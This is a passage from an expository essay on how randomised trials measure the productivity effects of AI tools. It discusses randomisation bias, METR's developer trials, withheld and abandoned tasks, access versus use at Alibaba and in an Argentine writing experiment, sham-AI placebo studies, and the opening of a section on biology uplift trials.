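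## How the prospect of randomisation changes who joins and which tasks they bring

A programmer who dislikes having to switch AI off can stay out of the trial, or join but hold back the tasks she wants AI for. Neither choice appears in the results, because she makes it before random assignment. Economists use the term randomisation bias for the difference between a trial and ordinary practice that arises because the prospect of random assignment changes who or what enters the trial. Volunteers for any study may differ from other people, for instance because they need the money. Randomisation bias includes only the difference due to random assignment, so it would disappear if the researchers ran the same study without it.

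### Training centres that refused a lottery

The economist James Heckman described this problem in a 1992 paper, *Randomization and Social Policy Evaluation*. One of his examples was an evaluation of US government job training under the Job Training Partnership Act. The organisers asked more than 200 local training centres to let a lottery decide which eligible applicants would be trained. Only 16 took part, and many of the others objected to turning people away at random. The evaluation therefore measured the effect of training only at centres willing to use a lottery, which may have had unusual managers or an unusual surplus of applicants.

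A lottery can also change who applies within a centre. Suppose a centre has room for 100 trainees and must assign a third of its applicants to the control group. It needs 150 applicants to fill its places, so it must recruit 50 people it would not normally have sought. Some of them will get training that would otherwise have gone to its usual clients.

Randomisation bias arises only if training affects people differently and those differences are related to who takes part. If training raised everyone's earnings by $500 a year, a trial at any 16 centres would give the right answer. Heckman and Smith (1995), in *Assessing the Case for Social Experiments*, observe that the most favourable case for experiments ignores differences in how people respond and treats the average effect as the main thing to learn.

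Congress responded to the job-training results by cutting the programme's funding for young people from $540 million in 1994 to $110 million in 1995. In a separate paper, Heckman and Smith asked how much the estimates depended on which centres were in the study.

In *Randomization and Social Policy Evaluation Revisited*, Heckman (1991, revised 2020) describes two waves of enthusiasm for randomised trials in economics. He calls them "Two Awakenings" because of their "near-religious zeal", and forecasts that the second will teach the same lessons as the first. METR is not an economics organisation, but its experience with its developers, described below, fits that forecast fairly well. METR found the problem in its own data.

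### A quarter of the eligible people missing in Britain

Heckman's example shows that centres refused, but not how many individuals a lottery keeps out. That number comes from a British trial of the Employment Retention and Advancement (ERA) programme, which offered people a time-limited package of financial incentives and personal advice once they were in work. The trial recruited about 16,000 people in six districts between October 2003 and April 2005. Most of the evidence on people missing from the trial concerns two groups in the New Deal, the government's welfare-to-work scheme: long-term unemployed people, who had to join the scheme, and unemployed lone parents, who had volunteered for it.

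*Dealing with randomisation bias in a social experiment* (Sianesi, 2012) counted the eligible people who never entered random assignment. Some formally refused, and others were "diverted", meaning that intake staff never put them forward.

| New Deal group | Diverted | Refused | Total missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term unemployed | 9% | 14% | 23% |
| Lone parents | 26.4% | 4% | 30.4% |
| Both groups | | | 26.6% |

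Most of the long-term unemployed people missing from the trial had refused to join. Few lone parents refused, but staff diverted more than a quarter of them away from the trial, so a researcher who looked only at refusals would have concluded that it included nearly all the lone parents.

Calling this randomisation bias requires knowing who would have taken part without a trial. If ERA had been ordinary policy, everyone eligible would have been entitled to the incentives and advice. People could have ignored the offer, but they could not have refused eligibility, and advisers could not have denied it to them. All the missing people were therefore missing because of the experiment. Some may have objected to the paperwork or to being studied rather than to random assignment, and the counts do not separate these reasons. Sianesi (2014) believed the ERA result to be the first empirical evidence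 of randomisation bias in a social experiment. The journal version, *Evidence of randomisation bias in a large-scale social experiment* (2017), describes it as an estimate of the causal effect of randomisation on who takes part.

It is harder to establish how much the missing quarter distorts the trial's estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ERA raised participants' earnings by £400 a year and would have done nothing for the missing people. The average effect over all eligible people would be 73.4% of £400, or about £294, so the trial would overstate it by £106. If the missing people would have gained as much as the participants, the trial's estimate would be correct.

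Administrative records help with half of this problem. They include the people missing from the trial, who did not get ERA, so they show these people's outcomes outside the trial and without the treatment, Y(0,0). Nobody can observe Y(0,1), what they would have earned with ERA in routine operation. Sianesi proposed a non-experimental way to estimate the effect on everyone the programme would have reached. Any such estimate needs an assumption about the missing people, for example that they would have responded like participants with similar work histories. The Department for Work and Pensions published two reports on what the gap implied for the programme's measured effects, both titled *Non-participation in the Employment Retention and Advancement Study*. Sianesi wrote the one on the first year, and Chowdry and Sianesi (2011) wrote the one on the fourth.

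### METR's early-2025 trial

ERA offered support that people could get only by entering the draw. People who badly wanted the support had good reason to accept the lottery, while those who expected little benefit had little to lose by refusing. This selection would make a trial overstate the average benefit. METR's trials created the opposite incentive. The developers already had AI tools, and joining meant giving them up on about half their tasks, so those who valued AI most had the most to lose by joining.

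For the early-2025 trial, METR looked for developers through its professional networks, two Reddit forums and the profiles of contributors to popular GitHub projects. Becker and colleagues report that 51 developers filled in an interest survey, and METR chose about 20 who had contributed a lot to their project and could take part. Several dropped out early. METR also stopped collecting work from three, two because their projects had paused and one because of widespread cheating. The 16 who remained had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

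A simulated coin flip decided whether developers could use AI on each task. (METR used a different random scheme for 25 early tasks, and leaving them out gives nearly the same result.) The developers promised to finish all their assigned tasks, in any order they liked, and reported their own working times. They completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden.

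The developers' forecasts implied that AI would cut their time by 24%. Among outside experts, 34 economists predicted a 39% cut and 54 machine-learning researchers predicted a 38% cut. METR instead found the 19% slowdown, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

That figure is not a plain comparison of averages, which would give a slowdown of 34%. By bad luck, the tasks in the AI arm were somewhat bigger. The developers had forecast that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, against 106 minutes for the tasks in the other arm. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the equation

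log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + error,

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The percentage change due to AI is e^β − 1, which came to 19%. The correction is legitimate because developers made the forecasts before the coin flip, so the flip cannot have influenced them. It also removes a good deal of noise, since the forecasts predicted the actual times fairly well.

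### Checking for artefacts

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, some of which concerned the experiment itself. The table gives the main checks on these.

| Possible artefact | Check | Slowdown found |
|---|---|---|
| Developers were using an unfamiliar editor for AI tasks | Keep only developers who used comparable editors in both arms | 24% |
| Developers misreported their times | Use the length of the screen recordings | 25%, against 24% from self-reports on the same tasks |
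| Some tasks never got a review, so later corrections were missing | Make two extreme assumptions about the missing time, favouring each arm in turn | 14% and 23% |
| Developers left tasks unfinished | Keep only developers who finished everything | 21% |

These checks make simple measurement errors an unlikely explanation for the slowdown, but they are less useful for judging how taking part may have changed behaviour. To see whether the trial had led developers to overuse AI, Becker and colleagues compared those who said they had used AI as normal with those who said they had experimented with it or used it as much as possible. They concluded that there was no clear difference, but elsewhere in the paper they describe a greater slowdown in the second group. With 16 developers, the evidence for either conclusion is weak, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any single comparison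 of this sort.

They also could not rule out that the order in which developers did their tasks affected the results. For example, a developer might do the tasks without AI first thing in the morning and leave the AI tasks for when she is tired. No developer reported doing this.

The checks all use data from tasks that developers submitted, so none can detect randomisation bias. Becker and colleagues raised the possibility that heavy users of AI had stayed away, but nobody had mentioned this during recruitment. After the trial, one developer said they would probably not take part again because they did not want to go without AI on half their work.

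Becker and colleagues sorted the tasks by how much time the developers had expected AI to save. AI did not slow the developers down on tasks where they had expected it to save at least a third of their time, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank. The developers were far too optimistic overall, but they could tell which tasks suited AI better, as they would need to do to keep those tasks out of a trial.

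### METR's late-2025 trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Ten developers returned from the early-2025 trial and 47 were new. They submitted over 800 tasks from 143 projects, some of which were smaller and less mature than those in the first trial. The procedure was much the same, but METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers had also begun to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole programming task with little supervision.

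| Developers | Change in time when AI is allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Over half a year, the returning developers appear to have gone from losing about a fifth of their time to saving about a fifth. Better AI tools probably account for some of this change, but six of the original developers did not return, the pay was lower and the tasks were different. Both of the later intervals include zero effect. METR thinks it likely that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than its early-2025 estimates showed, but describes its data as "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

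These figures are still cited, sometimes incorrectly. *Vibe Coding*, a review published in August 2026, cites them as METR's follow-up to the early-2025 trial and states that the estimate for the original developers was "essentially unchanged". But the point estimate had changed sign, although the two intervals overlap.

METR doubted its own results because of what developers told it. More developers than before did not want to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said in surveys that they were keeping some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it, explaining that "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed".

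### What withheld tasks do to the estimate

Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each taking 10 hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four. All ten take 100 hours without AI and 74 with it. The table shows what a perfectly run trial would find, ignoring chance variation, if she withheld some of the four tasks on which AI helps most.

| Tasks submitted | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Measured saving |
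|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100 | 74 | 26% |
| Eight, with two of the four withheld | 80 | 64 | 20% |
| Six, with all four withheld | 60 | 54 | 10% |

Each percentage is correct for the tasks in the trial, so the trial is internally valid. The error arises only when someone applies the 10% to all of the developer's work. This error is the same selection term as before, but it comes from which tasks enter the trial rather than which people do.

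Withholding tasks can also reverse the sign of the estimated effect. If AI made the six ordinary tasks take 10% longer, it would still save 14% of the time across all ten, but a trial missing the four tasks where AI helps most would find a 10% slowdown. Something like this could have happened in the early 2025 trial, though the evidence that developers were withholding tasks comes from the later one.

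The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably led developers to withhold more of the tasks on which AI saves a lot of time. Suppose a developer values an hour of her time at $200 and has to do a task that takes 5 hours with AI and 10 without. Outside the trial she would use AI, and the task would cost her $1,000. In the trial she has an even chance of being allowed to use AI, so the task takes 7.5 hours on average. If the trial pays $150 an hour, her net cost is $50 an hour, or $375 in all, and she submits the task. If it pays $50 an hour, her net cost is $150 an hour, or $1,125 in all, and she withholds it. At the lower rate she would still submit a 10-hour task on which AI saves only 10%, because it would cost her an average of $1,425 in the trial and $1,800 outside it.

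The same reasoning gives a general rule. Write v for the value of her time per hour and w for the pay, with w smaller than v. She submits a task only if the time it takes without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI, is less than

(v + w) / (v − w).

For this developer, the limit is 7 at $150 an hour and about 1.7 at $50 an hour. She would withhold the task that takes 20 hours without AI or 2 hours with it at either rate, because its ratio is 10. Lower pay leads to more withholding by reducing the limit, and better AI does so by raising the ratio on more of her tasks until they exceed it. The rule leaves out tedium, which real developers also care about and which money may not make up for. METR believes that developers' higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the increase and that the pay cut also contributed.

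### Tasks abandoned after the coin flip

Some developers submitted a task, learned that AI was forbidden and then never finished it. One completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Unlike withholding a task, which happens before randomisation, abandoning one because AI is forbidden depends on the assignment. Randomisation made the two sets of assigned tasks comparable, but the researchers have times only for the finished tasks, and those may not be comparable.

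Suppose half of a developer's tasks take 4 hours without AI and half take 16, and AI saves 25% on every task. Her average is 10 hours without AI and 7.5 with it. Suppose she also gives up on half of the long tasks when AI is forbidden. She then finishes one long task for every two short ones, and her average without AI falls to 8 hours. The measured saving is about 6%, although AI saves 25% on every task she submitted. If she abandons all the long tasks when AI is forbidden, her average without AI falls to 4 hours, and AI appears to make her work take almost twice as long.

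Abandonment makes these estimates wrong even for the tasks in the trial, so they lack internal validity. Adjusting for forecasts would correct the estimates in the example, because a developer knows in advance which tasks are long. It would not help with tasks that turn out to be much harder than they looked, which are the ones people tend to give up on. In the early-2025 trial, developers deliberately dropped 24 tasks, 11 of them because they proved too hard.

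Becker and colleagues asked the developers about the dropped tasks, reviewed the tasks by hand and concluded that the ban on AI had not caused developers to drop them. Developers also failed to finish 7 other tasks without AI and 6 with it, about 6% and 4% of the tasks in the respective arms. Such small and similar shares are unlikely to explain a 19% slowdown. Developers who finished all their no-AI tasks had a larger slowdown, of 42%, but that figure mostly reflects how unstable the results become when 16 people are split into subgroups.

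In the late-2025 trial, METR considered abandoned tasks a less severe problem than withheld tasks. Abandonment still matters because better sampling of developers and tasks would not correct it. The direction of the bias depends on which tasks people abandon. If they give up on long tasks when AI is forbidden, the trial underestimates how much time AI saves. But developers might also abandon AI-allowed tasks when the agent has written bad code, and the trial would then overestimate the savings because it timed only the tasks they finished.

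### Is METR's estimate a lower bound?

METR concluded that its late-2025 figures are likely a lower bound on how much AI helps these developers, because the selection of developers and tasks probably makes the measured time saving too small. The true saving for returning developers could still be below the estimated 18%, since the confidence interval extends to a 9% slowdown.

The argument holds only if AI helps more on the withheld tasks than on the submitted ones. Developers said it would, but they had been wrong about the average effect in early 2025. A blogger, TFD (2026), tested the idea on METR's released data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a time saving of 6% over the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks that developers had expected to take at least an hour longer without AI, and 5% on the rest. This agrees with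 the early-2025 finding that developers can rank their tasks. TFD chose the one-hour threshold after some experimentation, partly because it gave larger differences, so the gap may be exaggerated. The direction is still plausible because it appears in both trials.

TFD also makes a rough guess at the saving if no tasks or developers were missing. It assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers are missing, and that missing tasks gain about 7 percentage points more than submitted ones (the difference between 12% and 5%). Averaging submitted and missing tasks gives a saving of roughly 10% for the developers in the trial. For the missing developers, TFD starts from 25%, the largest saving estimated for any participant, and makes the same adjustment to get roughly 28%. The average of the two groups is about 20%. TFD deliberately chose values that lean towards large savings and did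 not offer the result as a best guess.

This 20% could be too high, because half is a generous assumption for the share of missing work. METR's survey found that 30% to 50% of developers were withholding some tasks, which doesn't mean that 30% to 50% of tasks were withheld, and METR thinks selection affects a minority of developers and tasks. The 20% could also be too low, because TFD could estimate the gain on missing tasks only from tasks that developers were willing to submit. The task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without it has a saving of 90%, far outside that range.

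The overall saving for the participants depends on two quantities that nobody has measured. Let q be the share of their work that they withheld, counted in hours without AI, and x the percentage saved on that work. With TFD's 6% for the submitted tasks, the saving over all their work is

(1 − q) × 6% + q × x.

If developers withheld a tenth of their work from the trial and AI saves 20% of the time on that work, the saving across all their work is 7.4%. If they withheld a third and AI saves 60% on it, the overall saving is 24%. METR's lower bound holds in both cases, but an employer would have a much stronger reason to buy AI tools in the second.

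Problems other than selection could also bias the estimate, and some could make it too high. Some developers told METR that the quality of their work differed between the arms, for instance in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. If they wrote less with AI, part of the time saved came from doing less work. Others said that they chose different tasks now that they had agents, favouring those AI is good at. Time saved on a task that nobody would have done before is worth less than the same time saved on an important one. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long the agent's task had taken, which could make the estimate too high or too low.

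Developers may also have become slower without AI. One participant compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Becker and colleagues had already warned that heavy use of AI might erode developers' skills, in which case a trial could find a speedup mainly because developers had become worse at working without AI. Their slower work is the right baseline for deciding whether to give up AI now, but not for measuring how much faster programmers have become since 2022.

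The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than METR's. Selection very probably made the measured saving too small, but METR did not measure the other errors, so their net effect is unknown. It would be fair to call the estimate "probably too low", but "lower bound" suggests that the other errors are small or also make the estimate too low.

Selection also makes it hard to track progress by repeating the trial. In the example with ten tasks, suppose a new model raises the saving on the four best tasks from 50% to 80% and doesn't change the saving on the other six. The saving over all ten rises from 26% to 38%. But if the developer submitted all ten tasks to the first trial and withholds those four from the second to avoid the risk of doing them without AI, the measured saving falls from 26% to 10%, and a reader who compared the two trials would conclude that AI had become less useful.

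## AI access assigned by a trial and AI use chosen in ordinary work

METR's trial randomly determined whether developers could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers still decided whether to use it, what to ask and how carefully to check the answers. In ordinary work, they make these decisions on every task, without random assignment or a researcher. The measured effect of AI therefore depends partly on how many of these decisions a trial leaves to its participants.

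### Access, encouragement and compulsion

A trial can give people access to AI and let them decide whether and when to use it, encourage them to use it with training and reminders, for instance, or require them to use it on every task. For example, a worker might have ten reports to write, each of which takes an hour without AI. Using AI saves her 20 minutes on each of four reports but adds 10 minutes to each of the other six, because she has to fix what it wrote.

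| Condition | Reports written with AI | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No access | 0 | 600 |
| Access, and she uses it only where it helps | 4 | 520 |
| Encouragement, and she also tries it on three others | 7 | 550 |
| Compulsory use | 10 | 580 |

In the notation Y(s,a), the last three rows are all Y(1,1), the outcome of a treated person in a trial. Yet the measured savings would be 80, 50 and 20 minutes for the same worker and software. Access saves the most time here only because she knows which reports suit AI, and a beginner might not.

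The time saved also depends on how carefully she checks the AI's text. If she saves 20 minutes when she skims it, and a careful check takes 15 minutes, checking carefully reduces the saving from free access from 80 minutes to 20. She may check more in a trial than she does for her employer if the trial pays for accuracy, and less if it rewards speed.

The condition without AI also varies between trials. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had given their control groups different resources, such as basic internet search, human experts or other software. One pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before GitHub's AI assistant Copilot arrived, so a trial of Copilot measures what it adds to autocomplete.

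### The effect of access and the effect of use

Let A be 1 for people whom the trial assigns access and 0 for everybody else, and let U be 1 for people who actually use AI. The intention-to-treat effect of access is the plain difference between the arms:

ITT = E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0].

To estimate the effect of use, researchers divide by the difference that access made to use:

Effect of use = ITT / (E[U | A = 1] − E[U | A = 0]).

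Economists call the result a local average treatment effect. "Local" means that it applies only to people who used AI because the trial gave them access. The table uses invented numbers to show why the division works, assuming that each worker saves 10 minutes if they use AI.

| Kind of worker | Number in 100 | Uses AI with access | Uses AI without access | Minutes saved by access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
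| Induced by access | 60 | Yes | No | 10 |
| Never uses AI | 30 | No | No | 0 |
| Uses AI regardless | 10 | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| All | 100 | 70% | 10% | 6 |

Access saves an average of 6 minutes across all workers, and the whole saving comes from the 60 who changed their behaviour. Dividing 6 by 0.6, the difference between 70% and 10%, gives the average saving among those 60, which is 10 minutes.

This requires that access affect the outcome only through use, which is the exclusion restriction again, and that access put nobody off using AI. Even then, the 10-minute estimate may not apply to the 30 workers who never used the tool, perhaps because it would have wasted their time. An employer who plans to offer AI and let staff decide needs the 6-minute estimate, provided that staff would take it up as often as they did in the trial. Neither estimate is enough for an employer who plans to make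 AI compulsory.

### Customer service at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the effects of both access and use from a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. The experiment ran for four weeks in January and February 2024, so the software is now old, but the paper documents the difference between access and use unusually well. The participants were 5,940 customer-service agents with less than a year in the job, who used text chat to answer shoppers' complaints about refunds, exchanges and deliveries. Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of them, chosen at random. At the start of each chat, the assistant displayed a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. The agent could send the text with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

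Of the agents with access, 17.9% never used the assistant and 6.2% used it in every chat. On an average day, an agent used it in 28.7% of chats.

| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −8.2% | −32.3% |
| Length of the chat | −1.1% | −4.2% |
| Customer's rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
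| Customers back with the same problem within three days | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The effects of use are roughly four times the effects of access because access raised the share of chats in which agents used the assistant by about 25 percentage points. "Use" here means going from using the assistant in no chats to using it in all of them. Few agents did that, so the second column is largely an extrapolation. It assumes that the assistant would help as much in chats where agents ignored it as in chats where they used it. These two sets of chats differed, since agents used the assistant more when a customer was making contact for the first time and less when they were handling many chats at once.

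The exclusion restriction is also open to doubt. Ni and colleagues counted an agent as a user only if she sent the suggested text or copied it to edit. An agent who read the diagnosis and typed her own reply counted as a non-user, although the assistant may have helped her. If this was common, access had effects beyond those of measured use, and dividing the effect of access by measured use overstates the effect of each use. Ni and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of access among agents who never used the assistant. This is reassuring about agents who ignored it altogether, but it is weaker evidence about those who read the suggestions and used some of them.

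Use of the assistant and its effects varied widely between agents. Ni and colleagues sorted agents into five groups by their customer ratings before the experiment. The lowest-rated group used the assistant in 39.3% of chats, and access raised their ratings by 0.81 points. In the highest-rated group, which used it in only 18.3% of chats, access lowered ratings by 0.28 points and made customers slightly more likely to come back with the same problem. Ratings in groups sorted this way move towards the average even without the assistant, so the result depends on comparing treated agents with controls in the same group, as Ni and colleagues say they do.

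Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted the best agents' routine. When they had it, these agents spent longer in other customers' chats before returning to the first one, and they answered more slowly in the later stages. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because nobody randomised how agents divided their attention. But the finding casts some doubt on the idea that people left to themselves will use AI where it helps, because the best agents were more sceptical of the assistant and used it least, and they still did worse with it.

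In some respects the trial was much closer to ordinary work than METR's trials. The agents did their usual jobs for real customers. Only the agents could see the AI's suggestions, so no AI label could influence the customers' ratings.

### Contamination in a trial of business writing

At Alibaba, only treated agents could use the assistant being tested, but trials on the open internet have less control. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina in late 2025 to complete a business task on their own computers. An email from an imaginary boss described a problem at a business such as a cafeteria. Participants had to read a short report, work out the cause and reply with a solution. About half the participants had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in the same browser window.

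Treated participants could choose whether to use the assistant, but they were encouraged to use it and were offered a short tutorial first. Participants could earn up to about $18 in supermarket vouchers, more than 15 hours' pay at the Argentine minimum wage, for an experiment that took 21 minutes on average. The payment depended only on the quality of their answers, whether or not they used the assistant. Under these conditions, 84% of treated participants used the assistant, far more than at Alibaba.

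The same payment gave controls a reason to cheat. Cruces and colleagues told everyone not to consult outside sources, displayed a warning when someone left the page and saved a copy of each answer every minute. Among controls, 31% left the page during the task. The researchers searched those participants' answers for direct signs of AI, such as emojis or fragments of a chatbot conversation, and found them for 6% of the control group. Another 7% had left the page and then added a block of text all at once, as treated participants did when they pasted from the assistant, bringing the share of controls suspected of using AI to 13%.

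Access to AI raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among less-educated participants and by 0.83 among more-educated ones. This narrowed the more-educated group's lead from 0.55 standard deviations to 0.14.

These are effects of access, and contamination makes them smaller. Write t for the share of the treated arm that uses AI and c for the share of the control arm that does. If AI helps all users equally, then

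ITT = (t − c) × effect of use.

If no controls used AI, the ITT effect would be t times the effect of use, where t is the share of the treated arm that used AI. Contamination removes a fraction c/t of that, where c is the share of controls that used AI. Among less educated participants, 81% of the treated arm and 11% of the controls used AI. Dividing the ITT effect of 1.24 standard deviations by the 0.70 difference in use gives an effect of use of about 1.77 standard deviations. Without contamination, access would have raised scores by about 1.44 standard deviations, so contamination removed about 14% of the effect. It would remove half in a trial where 80% of the treated arm and 40% of the controls used AI.

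Both checks can miss someone who consulted a chatbot on a phone and typed the answer by hand without leaving the page. If the true share of less-educated controls who used AI was 30% instead of 11%, the effect of access without contamination would be nearly 2 standard deviations. Dropping the suspected cheats from the control arm would not fix the comparison, because the treated arm would still include people who would have cheated if denied AI.

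Paskov and colleagues point out that short, closely supervised sessions keep the control arm from using AI, but resemble real work less than studies lasting weeks do. In those longer studies, participants can share tips or open a chatbot at home.

Whether contamination is an error also depends on the decision the trial is meant to inform. An employer whose staff already use their own chatbots wants to know what a company assistant would add, and comparison with a control arm that has no AI would overstate this. But the 13% who broke the rules in an experiment are a poor guide to how many would use AI where nobody had forbidden it.

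Ordinary take-up could reverse the main result. If 40% of less-educated people and 80% of more-educated people used AI at work, and each user gained as much as the induced users did in the experiment, the less-educated group would gain about 0.7 standard deviations on average and the more-educated group about 0.9. The gap between them would grow to roughly 0.8 standard deviations. Cruces and colleagues warn that unequal adoption could weaken or reverse the equalising effect.

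### Experiments with AI that does not exist

No participant in an open trial wrongly believes that AI is helping them, so the trial cannot measure the outcome Y(1,0,1). Researchers in human-computer interaction have created this false belief by deceiving participants.

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports two online experiments with word puzzles, one with 369 people and the other with 100. The researchers told some participants that an AI system would adjust the difficulty to suit them, for example by watching them through their webcam. No such system existed, and the puzzles were equally hard for everyone. The participants who believed in it expected to do better, and in the second experiment they also thought afterwards that they had done better. Their error rates did not differ significantly. People with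 higher expectations solved more puzzles, but this may be because people who are good at puzzles expect more of themselves.

*Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk taking*, from the Finnish research institute HIIT, describes a later experiment in which a sham brain-computer interface changed how people played a card game. The 27 participants believed that an AI controlled the interface and that it was helping them to track the losing cards, and they took greater risks. The researchers had rigged the game so that losing cards almost never appeared, which can only have strengthened the belief.

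Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tried to lower expectations instead. Their 64 participants had to identify letters that flashed up for a twentieth of a second, once with a sham AI supposedly switched on and once with it off. Half had heard that the system improves performance, and half that it makes performance worse and raises stress. Both groups expected to do better with the AI on, and on average they did. A statistical model of their decisions suggested that they also took in information faster. The researchers repeated the part about expectations online with 95 people and again found that a negative description did not lower expectations. In Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, Welsch concluded that many studies in the field may have been skewed in favour of AI.

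The newest results support that worry less when researchers measure performance directly. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. In one round the students believed that machine learning was smoothing the cursor's path, and in another that AI was adapting the mouse to signals from a sensor under their left hand. Neither system was real. Expected performance rose from 3.6 with the plain mouse to about 5.6 with the sham systems on a seven-point scale. A combined measure of speed and accuracy was 5.54 bits per second with the plain mouse and 5.57 and 5.60 with the shams, a difference of about 1% at most. Error rates, reported workload and usability ratings did not reliably differ.

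Von Felten and colleagues tested only 28 people, so they could easily have missed a small effect. Pointing with a mouse is also a practised movement, which leaves little room for extra effort to improve it. In interviews, participants still called the supposedly AI-assisted mouse "smoother" and "faster", and none suspected a trick.

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 participants did three tasks with real GPT or Claude models, which were sometimes described as a stronger or weaker model from the same family. This let the experiment vary the model's quality separately from the quality people were led to expect. Participants' evaluations followed their expectations more than the model's performance.

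Together, these experiments suggest that beliefs about AI affect what people predict and often what they report, but have small or inconsistent effects on measured performance. These beliefs are therefore more likely to bias a trial that relies on participants' own estimates of how much AI helped them than one that uses completion times or work graded by someone else.

Sham experiments leave out the most likely way for belief to affect performance, which is by changing how people use the tool. Participants have no tool, so those who expect a lot from AI cannot consult it more often or check its answers less. At Alibaba, the more sceptical agents used the assistant less. Such behaviour is part of the interaction between belief and treatment, which a sham cannot measure because it tests only the effect of belief on its own.

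### Expectation as error or as part of use

Practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 said that blinding participants in trials of real AI is often infeasible, because people talk to the AI openly and the conversation is central to the task. Researchers can still conceal the arm from whoever assesses the results, which addresses the graders' expectations but not the participants'. In the Argentine experiment, for example, the students who graded a tenth of the answers by hand did not know which participants had access to the assistant.

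Participants' expectations can be a confound or part of realistic use, depending on the decision the trial is meant to inform. A company comparing a new model with the last one would want to remove the effect of expectations, because the difference between two trials could otherwise reflect publicity as well as capability. An employer deciding whether to buy the tool has more reason to keep that effect, since staff will have read the same publicity.

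A one-hour trial can still mislead the employer, because participants who think highly of AI may not encounter the error that would change their minds during it, whereas daily users probably will. Paskov and colleagues also warn against comparing studies that framed the AI differently, and the sham experiments support this warning for participants' ratings.

### From the first weeks to settled use

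Use of the Alibaba assistant rose steadily over the four weeks. Nearly all of the growth came from agents sending its text unchanged, while the share of chats in which they edited it first barely changed. Agents may have learned when to trust the assistant, or they may have become less careful. In either case, the four-week average covers a period when they were still changing how they used it.

Use of AI can also fall during a trial. Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, studied 11 teaching assistants in a university machine-learning course over a semester. After grading a student's answer, the assistants could choose to write comments to the student. For a random selection of answers, a browser extension offered them a draft written with AI. As the semester went on, they used these drafts less and gave less feedback overall, though they still gave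 more when they had a draft.

People can benefit from AI as much or more when they use it less. Suppose a new user tries AI on 60 of her 100 tasks in the first week and saves an average of 2 minutes on each, or 120 minutes in all. Six months later she uses it on only the 30 tasks that suit it and saves an average of 10 minutes on each, or 300 minutes in all. A trial of the first week would find more use but less than half the saving. Such a trial could instead overstate the later saving if her early enthusiasm made her work faster.

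People also become more skilled with AI outside trials. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected AI to help a complete novice little, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. Another said repeating a study with the same people six months later would give a different result, because everyone would know the tools better. Training participants beforehand makes them more alike in skill, but it can also make them better users than most people.

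Access to AI also changes which tasks people do. In Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment, AI drafts made teaching assistants 10.8 percentage points more likely to write any feedback. Writing it took about as long with a draft as without. Their total time rose by about 10 seconds per answer because they wrote feedback they would otherwise have skipped, so measuring time alone would wrongly suggest that AI had slowed them down. The true difference may be larger, since the same assistants worked with and without drafts and could reuse an idea from a draft on an answer without one.

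In a trial with fixed tasks, participants cannot respond to AI access by changing which work they do. The Argentine participants all answered one email, so the experiment could show that they answered it better, but not whether they would take on different work if they had the assistant every day. A trial that gave people months to rearrange their work would show more, but keeping a comparison group for that long is hard. Alibaba gave the assistant to all its agents the day after the experiment ended, so there was no longer a control group that could show whether its best agents learned to work with it.

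## Laboratory trials of AI help for novices in biology

The trials with Alibaba's agents and METR's developers enrolled the people whose use of AI the researchers wanted to understand. In biology, AI companies and governments want to know whether AI would help an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work, but researchers cannot recruit attackers, so they give law-abiding novices harmless tasks that require similar skills.

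According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of such capabilities. It argues that well-reported results help governments avoid too much or too little caution, and that a report should state which threat the test concerns and what results would confirm or rule out a dangerous capability.

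Many tests of AI in biology consist of written questions. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the virologists' own specialities. One of the people behind the largest laboratory trial wrote for METR that it was still unclear whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

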